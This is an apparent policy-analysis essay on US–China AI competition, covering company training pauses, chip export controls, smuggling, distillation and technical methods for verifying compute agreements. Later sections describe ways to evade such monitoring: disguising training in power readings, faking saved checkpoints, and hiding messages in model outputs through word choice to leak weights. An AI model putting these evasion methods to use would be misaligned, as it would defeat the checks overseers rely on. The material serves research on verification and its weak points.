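OpenAI's two pauses are weaker evidence about rivalry with China. Each lasted about two weeks or less, while Chinese models were months behind, so OpenAI could stop without giving up much of the US lead. Both pauses also followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and exposed it to pressure from politicians, so they do not show that it would stop for a danger nobody outside had noticed.

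A shortage of compute may have made slowing down more attractive. Early in September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at about the same time the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much of its capacity. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers. There is no evidence that this caused either pause, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down as well as reasons to move fast.

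Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes the announcement. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an incident, according to Anthropic. That makes it better evidence of restraint, though outsiders cannot easily tell when Anthropic would otherwise have been ready.

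### The White House Accord

The accord that technology executives signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 is meant to get American companies to take the same precautions together. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it encourages, among other things, steps similar to using "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within a company and have much the same access as its employees.

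The promises became more specific on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer has joined it, but it shows that close competitors can accept shared duties without waiting for China, even under a president who rejects any slowdown. These duties are much less demanding than a pause. A company can hire an auditor without delaying a model, so the accord will not be seriously tested until an auditor objects to a release.

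### Three causes that look alike

Foreign rivalry is only one possible reason for weaker safety promises. American companies also compete with one another, and each needs revenue to pay for its chips and satisfy its investors. Even a company with no competitors would lose sales by delaying a product.

The timing is reasonably consistent with foreign rivalry as an explanation. Google DeepMind and OpenAI published their competitor clauses within three months of the release of DeepSeek's R1, which had shown how close a Chinese company was. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026, when the best Chinese models were close behind on Artificial Analysis's index. The pauses came later in the year, and the gap had widened by December.

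But domestic competition could also explain the timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were releasing rival models throughout the period, and they were closer to one another than to any Chinese company. The clauses do not show which competition mattered, because since 2024 they have referred to other developers in general, whereas Anthropic's 2023 exception gave a rogue state as its example. A developer that lowers its safeguards could therefore be responding to DeepSeek, xAI or both.

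Companies describe competition differently depending on what they are arguing for. When Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls in May 2026, it warned that a close race with China would encourage companies to release models without proper testing. When it changed its own safety commitments three months earlier, it mentioned competitors without naming a country. In his November essay, Amodei opposed a complete halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he also called a commercial "race to the bottom" very real. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise treats commercial and national competition as overlapping. None of these statements shows which kind of competition led to a particular change in safety commitments.

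Competition can also improve safety. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies come under pressure to copy it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is some evidence for this, but exceptions that let a developer relax its commitments when competitors are careless have spread too.

These causes call for different remedies. A US law could stop American companies from undercutting one another on safety, but it would not bind Chinese companies. An agreement with China could ease rivalry between the two countries without reducing competition among American companies. Neither would remove companies' need for revenue, although fines or liability for accidents could make carelessness less profitable.

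A national law would also help show whether domestic competition or foreign rivalry does more to discourage American companies from accepting safety duties. Amodei has proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. If American companies accepted these duties once their domestic rivals had them too, even though Chinese developers were not bound, domestic competition was probably the larger obstacle. If they asked for exemptions whenever a strong Chinese model appeared, foreign rivalry would be a better explanation, though companies that just wanted to sell their products sooner could make the same request.

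## Export controls and the spread of capability

The United States cannot require Chinese laboratories to test their models, but it can limit the chips they buy, and it has tried to do so since October 2022. The effect of these controls is hard to isolate because there is no clean comparison group. The first rule came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the controls and China's rush into language models began at nearly the same time. European companies, the closest comparison, could buy any Nvidia chip throughout this period, and none has caught up with the American leaders. China might therefore have lagged even with unlimited chips.

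### How a chip rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, sets a performance threshold for chips. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

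Anyone who wants to send a chip above the limit to China needs a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review a seller has a real chance of approval. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because it uses American technology. After a sale, officials can carry out an end-use check, visiting the buyer to see whether the chips are where they should be. They cannot do this often. In 2025 a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS can also put a company it distrusts on the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it American goods or technology.

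| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, and licences for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights (never enforced) |
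| April–July 2025 | Washington stops sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, then allows them |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries |

Nvidia responded to each threshold by building a chip just below it. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover these chips too. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it also added measures against evasion, including a licence requirement for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a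 TPP of about 2,400.

Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials had questioned the company about alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging purchases, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October.

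The H200 was a much larger concession, with nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, arrange independent testing of the chips in the United States, and check who the customers are and who could use the chips remotely. The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). None of these conditions concerns how buyers test their models or what they release, although Chinese developers' demand for the chips gave Washington an opportunity to ask for safety tests.

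### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Singapore's Megaspeed and similar firms filled data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way. American law covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

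Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may also have bought chips outright. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence and had needed one since 2023. Some exporters had probably not been following the requirement, since BIS would otherwise have had little reason to explain it two and a half years later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), filed on 16 November, closed much of the rental route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power. Data centres that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". All shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless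 the chips are for an American company and the seller files reports.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, either in one data centre or across several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, these chips could perform about half the computation used for Russia's GigaChat 4 and about 0.5% of that used for xAI's Grok 4. A Chinese developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from many separate data centres to serve customers and run experiments, but a frontier training run needs closely connected chips.

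BIS's exemption for recommendation systems could be a bigger weakness. Online retailers and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show their customers, but the chips that run them can also train a language model. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's leading AI developers, run such businesses. Someone at the data centre would have to notice if a company switched its chips from running a recommendation system to training a language model.

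Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expects the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting any single company would, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The deadline for existing data centres has not passed, so it is too early to check her prediction. The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", so enforcement may depend on a department that did not want it.

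### China's compute and chip output

The controls have most clearly affected hardware. At the end of 2025 China had perhaps 10–12% of the world's AI computing power, about a third of it smuggled. Scarcity also raised prices. In mid-2025 the Financial Times found Chinese traders selling servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips for about 50% more than the American price.

Huawei's output is growing from a low base. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports in September said it planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Those would have the computing power of nearly 500,000 Nvidia H100s. Chipmakers worldwide had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

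Some of Huawei's earlier chips were not fully Chinese either. By one CSIS estimate, TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's processors, enough for a million 910Cs, from orders placed through an intermediary. TSMC cut off the intermediary in 2024, leaving SMIC to make Huawei's chips with its slower DUV process. The November 2026 rule makes a repeat harder. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is Chinese.

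Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These people have a reason to stress the shortage, since it excuses their lag and may persuade Beijing to allow imports. But they also contradict Chinese officials and state media, who tend to present the controls as futile.

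### How the capability gap has moved

The effect on model performance is much weaker. According to the Stanford AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025 on a ranking based on users' votes. The index's 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7%. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, the gap was four points in January 2026 and 18 in December.

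The gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls and widened after it had allowed sales of the H20 and H200. It is more likely that the controls work slowly than that they helped China. Chips bought before a rule stay useful for years, and Chinese companies could use stockpiles, weaker legal chips and rented ones. Meanwhile, American companies kept buying more chips, so the difference in hardware grew. The wider gap in the autumn of 2026 may be a delayed effect of the controls, but a few strong American releases could also have caused it. Another year of data would help distinguish between these explanations, especially once the new rule on data centres takes full effect.

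### Preserving the lead or speeding up substitution

Anthropic credits the controls with preserving the American lead. It believes Chinese laboratories cannot make up for a lack of chips through efficiency for long, because more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better methods. Before the recent scandal, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued instead that American companies should compete in China to hold back Chinese rivals. He told an interviewer in April that to "concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. Anthropic and Nvidia have equally clear commercial interests in their positions.

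The H200 tested Huang's argument. If Chinese companies were turning to Huawei only because they could not buy from Nvidia, they should have come back when Washington relaxed the rules, and they did. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia shipped its first H200s there in August but forecast no data-centre revenue from China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at a guess of $30,000 each. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

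The Chinese government was much less keen. The same article reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. An H200 has about the same computing speed as an H100, so those chips would have added almost a third to the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. They also have more computing power than all the 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Demand for H200s was therefore weak only because Beijing held it down, giving up a large amount of computing power in the short term to protect its own chipmakers.

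That supports part of the substitution argument, because Beijing's preference for Chinese chips outlasted the American ban. It does not show that the ban created the preference, since China set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan a year later, long before the controls. Still, the sudden stop to H20 sales in April 2025 must have made dependence on Nvidia look riskier. The controls probably sped up substitution, while leaving China with less compute than it would otherwise have had. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile for Washington depends on whether the next few years of AI matter more than the decade after.

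On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim head, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. The cause may have been Beijing's import limits, the American rule of the previous day or Nvidia's political troubles at home. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Huang, who had resigned that month, returned on 23 November to what AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes as pressure from both governments.

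### Smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend heavily on the method. Reporters and prosecutors can establish a minimum by adding up the contracts and shipments they find. In 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. To estimate a total, researchers must also judge how much trade remains undetected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents covers all years through 2025 and measures computing power instead of the number of chips, so both estimates can be right.

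In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but less than 2% of its shipments went there, because many companies order through Singapore and receive the goods elsewhere. Most of those deliveries were probably legal, so the figures do not establish how much buyers evaded export controls.

Court cases account for a small part of the estimated trade. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the server, that would be roughly 70,000 H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of Epoch's median estimate. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of chips. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers that went to Malaysia and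 may have contained Nvidia chips. These cases show that large-scale smuggling happens, but they are consistent with either end of Epoch's range.

#### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed's case is harder to classify. It could legally rent computing time to Chinese companies, but investigators are trying to establish whether it also let restricted chips reach unauthorised users. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singaporean police checked a site that month and interviewed the chief executive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry.

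The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List only in late November 2026, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof. One of the seven is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said it had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says it complies with American export rules, and no criminal charges against it have been reported.

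The United States blacklisted Megaspeed more than two years after investigators first became suspicious. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen". The delay suggests roughly how slowly an export control can respond even when officials know where to look. By comparison, a follower that restarted in secret in Gan's main example would need at most 12 months to catch up.

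### Distillation

A developer that lacks chips can also train on the outputs of someone else's model, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It based the attribution on internet addresses, account data and patterns in the requests. In a memo to Congress that month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic's policy paper later cited Chinese sources too, including a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend.

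Only Anthropic can see the full records behind its figures. DeepSeek said in material published with its 2025 Nature paper that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained some. In response to Anthropic's accusation, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, said that 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much to DeepSeek. Others pointed out that American companies had trained their own models on authors' work without permission.

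The importance of distillation is hard to judge. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 20 trillion that Sber planned for GigaChat 4. But developers can use the answers late in training, when a small amount of good material can teach a model to reason or use tools. Distillation could therefore save a laboratory months of work on a particular skill, but it would still need compute for everything else. Anthropic says that distillation needs a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip rules might limit it a little.

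Distillation is difficult to block outright because the requests it relies on look much like any others. Companies can close suspicious accounts and warn one another, and a bill in Congress would target the practice. But the most useful models have the most customers, so distillers will always have a lot of ordinary traffic to hide in.

### Open models, hiring and theft

Chip rules do not affect models that anyone can download. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have stopped their release either, because it covered only closed model weights (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). A country that lost access to Claude or GPT could download an open-weight model only about four months behind them, if it had the chips to run it. The availability of these models weakens American control over third countries as well as over China.

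Researchers also carry knowledge across borders. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had some experience in the United States. Tighter visa or hiring rules could slow one source of expertise, but China already trains much of its own talent. Such rules would also hurt American laboratories, which rely on many Chinese-born researchers.

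Theft of a model's weights could make the chip rules almost irrelevant to that model, because the thief would need compute only to run it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with Chinese companies, he had copied files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them. Those files would have helped someone build a computing system, which takes years, whereas stolen weights can be used at once. RAND's assessment of laboratory security suggests that no company can yet reliably protect weights from the best state hackers.

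### A control on American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American developer, withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although President Trump's executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

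An American export rule can affect a product's use within the United States because the law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An online model has users of many nationalities, and a company may find it simpler to cut off everyone than to check each user's nationality.

The controls took a frontier model out of use within days, which they have never done to a Chinese model. They worked quickly because Anthropic has to obey American law. Threatening to cut off chips does not give Washington similar power over a model that Moonshot has already trained. The government has shown that it will stop a release, but it has no published category for model weights that would help companies predict its next intervention. The Diffusion Rule's category for weights never took effect, and the November rule abolished it five months after the episode.

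### Partners and suppliers

American controls would be much weaker without other countries, since Dutch and Japanese companies make the lithography machines and South Korean ones make most of the memory. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). CoCom's members had to refuse sales, which is a harder promise than identifying weak points. The declaration will matter more if supplier countries later match American restrictions, including limits on servicing machines Chinese chipmakers already own.

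Washington also uses threats. With the November rule, BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip purchases. Singapore has reason to cooperate, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the Megaspeed listing that he did not want companies to use the country to get around American controls. But five countries now need American permission for chips because of what some companies did there, and Brazil and Indonesia are also founding members of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. American pressure over chips could push such countries closer to China.

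### Controls as bargaining leverage

The United States and China have used export controls against each other before. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List to cover companies at least half owned by listed companies. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to suspend both measures for a year, and neither side asked for anything on AI safety. The agreement showed that export controls can win concessions, but also that China has leverage of its own.

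Views differ on whether the United States should tighten or loosen its controls to get a safety agreement. The news site Domino Theory collected four views in May 2026. McGuire wanted tighter controls alongside narrow safety talks, so that the United States could write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them. Bessent also thought China was willing to talk because it was behind, though he did not say what part the controls played. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, warned that treating Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical talks on safety harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby called the controls "an act of aggression" and suggested relaxing them in exchange for a safety pact.

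Events since then do not fully fit any of these views. Washington tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for more coordination on AI risks, so a new restriction does not automatically end discussion of those risks. But a lead of four to nine months has not persuaded China to accept a limit. McGuire's strategy may need a much longer lead. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile laggard that is still in the race may take greater risks to catch up, so building that lead could be dangerous.

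Under Mallaby's exchange, Washington could not get much for H200s, because Beijing is turning them away. Xi asked for looser controls on advanced chips in September, so he may want newer processors or the equipment to make them. Providing either would reduce the American lead, immediately in the case of chips and permanently in the case of equipment. Within 20 months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200 and then tightened other rules, so Beijing could reasonably doubt that a concession would last as long as the limit it had accepted in return. The offer will also lose value as Huawei's chips improve, which is a reason to make it sooner.

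The controls also affect how easily anyone could check an agreement. While Chinese developers depend on Nvidia and TSMC, those companies' sales records show roughly how many chips should exist. Some smuggled chips are missing from the records, and a Chinese company that declared them to American inspectors would expose its suppliers to prosecution. Chips from SMIC never enter those records. If the controls push China to make more of its own chips, inspectors will have to rely more on Chinese records and on finding the hardware themselves.

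## Checking compliance

An agreement to limit frontier training would require inspectors to establish where each country's AI chips are, what they are used for and whether any others are hidden. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so close supervision of declared data centres achieves little if nobody can find undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that they concentrate on supervising chips that inspectors already know about.

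Most methods for checking compliance focus on chips because anyone can secretly copy code and data. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of power.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to track. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's supply chain, because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and governments could halt production at any plant they could not track. But their analysis leaves out politics, and China would be slow to accept a rule that could close SMIC.

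For chips already in use, inspectors would start from a register in which owners list their chips and where they are kept. Outside researchers can compile part of this register without a treaty. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch looked only for large data centres, and those it has identified hold 15% of the total.

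Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips on the register. If 1% were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time, however long the register was. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest adding hard-to-copy identity marks and tamper-evident cameras. Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. None of these checks would reveal chips that the owner never registered.

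#### Satellites and power records

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
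| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

In a test, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But none of these sites was deliberately hidden, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that a determined state might conceal even the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

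Electricity records are another clue because a data centre uses roughly the same amount of power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories do too, so inspectors would have to follow up many false leads. They would also need records from local utilities, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify.

#### Timed signals

A chip can also help to prove its location. A server that the inspectors trust sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. If the server gets the signed number back after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, because the signal had to go there and back. Signals travel through real networks more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer.

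Timing a chip's replies to a server would be useful against smuggling. A chip that answered a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would have to be within about 1,500 km, so it could not be in mainland China, which is at least 1,900 km away. The method would be less useful for an agreement with China itself, because a secret Chinese site could easily be within 1,500 km of the registered one. A state might also copy the chip's secret key into another device at the registered address, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key.

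### What declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its owner is using it as declared. The most direct test is to repeat some of the declared work. Baker and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues and a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives the inspectors a hash of each copy and of the code and data. A hash is a short string that reveals nothing about a file but changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random. On computers that both sides trust, they start from the copy saved at the beginning of each interval, run the declared code on the declared data and compare the result with the next copy. If the two match, the developer probably trained the model as it said.

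When chips repeat a training calculation, the result usually matches the developer's saved copy of the model only approximately, because small rounding differences build up. The test has to allow for these differences, so a dishonest developer could construct saved copies that pass it without having done the training. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors would need extra tests to catch such fakes.

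Even after a perfect match, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with what the data centre could have done, because the chips might also have done undeclared work. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s, which can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and the developer declares 2.5 × 10²⁶. The missing 10²⁶ operations might be a secret training run, or the chips might have averaged only 29% of their top speed. To tell which, inspectors would need a good independent estimate of how efficiently the declared work should have run.

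#### Recording the traffic

Inspectors could also record everything that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to do this. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors, while the developer keeps the original data. The inspectors later select some hashes at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation. If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

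Neither country would trust a processor the other had built, so the design relies on optical splitters that give each side its own copy of the signal. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has changed the hashes. The device also overwrites unused parts of each data packet and evens out the timing of the packets, because a developer could hide messages in either.

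The largest remaining gap is that a developer could hide messages in the model's answers by choosing among equally plausible words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about a tenth of a bit per token even if inspectors repeated the computation. At that rate, a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that gives exactly the same result every time would help close the gap, and DeepSeek released such software in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

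The device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts, but Cankaya and colleagues have not yet demonstrated it in hardware. It depends on physical security, since one unmonitored cable would defeat it. It would keep most of the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it would not stop the work itself. Devices that recorded the traffic between individual chips would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require companies to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

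#### Recognising training from power use

A chip's electricity use follows a different pattern during training than during inference (running a finished model). In training, each update to the model's parameters causes a short dip in power that does not occur in inference. Inspectors could look for these dips without seeing the model or its data.

The cheapest sensors for checking compliance are those already built into Nvidia chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from these sensors to identify training on nine types of chip with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the disguised workloads that were hardest to identify. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings, even though the operator's own software reports them.

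A sensor that belongs to the inspectors avoids that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Five-second recordings were enough to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. Detectors built without examples of the disguise being tested still identified three of the four at least 99% of the time. They identified the fourth, which mixed small updates into a stream of inference, only 48–88% of the time, but adding a rule that checked for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

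A state could invent a disguise that nobody has tested, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it raise an alarm at anything else. On a test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A real system would need far fewer false alarms per chip or a way to combine readings from many chips.

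The detector also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added a small amount of training to the recordings, the detector stopped detecting some hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and keep testing the detector on work they knew was prohibited.

A meter on a whole building would be cheaper than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm that needs only two readings a second. It identified at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector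 still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way within a day.

In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93–267%, so 100 disguised chips did the work of about 27 to 52 undisguised ones. But the power data were simulated, and the detector also reacts to other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm.

These methods can show that a chip is probably training a model, but not which model or on what data. Most agreements would allow some training, so Baker and colleagues treat these methods as a supplement to stronger checks.

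#### Chips that report on themselves

Some chips already have security features that could help inspectors. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of everything the chip does. Confidential computing lets inspectors test a model without seeing the model and without the developer seeing the test. UK AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software.

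Signed records would give inspectors a clearer view than any external sensor, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these security features in 2024 alone. Companies usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American inspectors would also have to trust records signed by Huawei chips.

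Some researchers would go further and build chips or servers that block prohibited work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, as still at an early design stage. Such hardware would prevent violations as well as detect them, but whoever approved the work could also switch off a rival's AI. Requiring both countries to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

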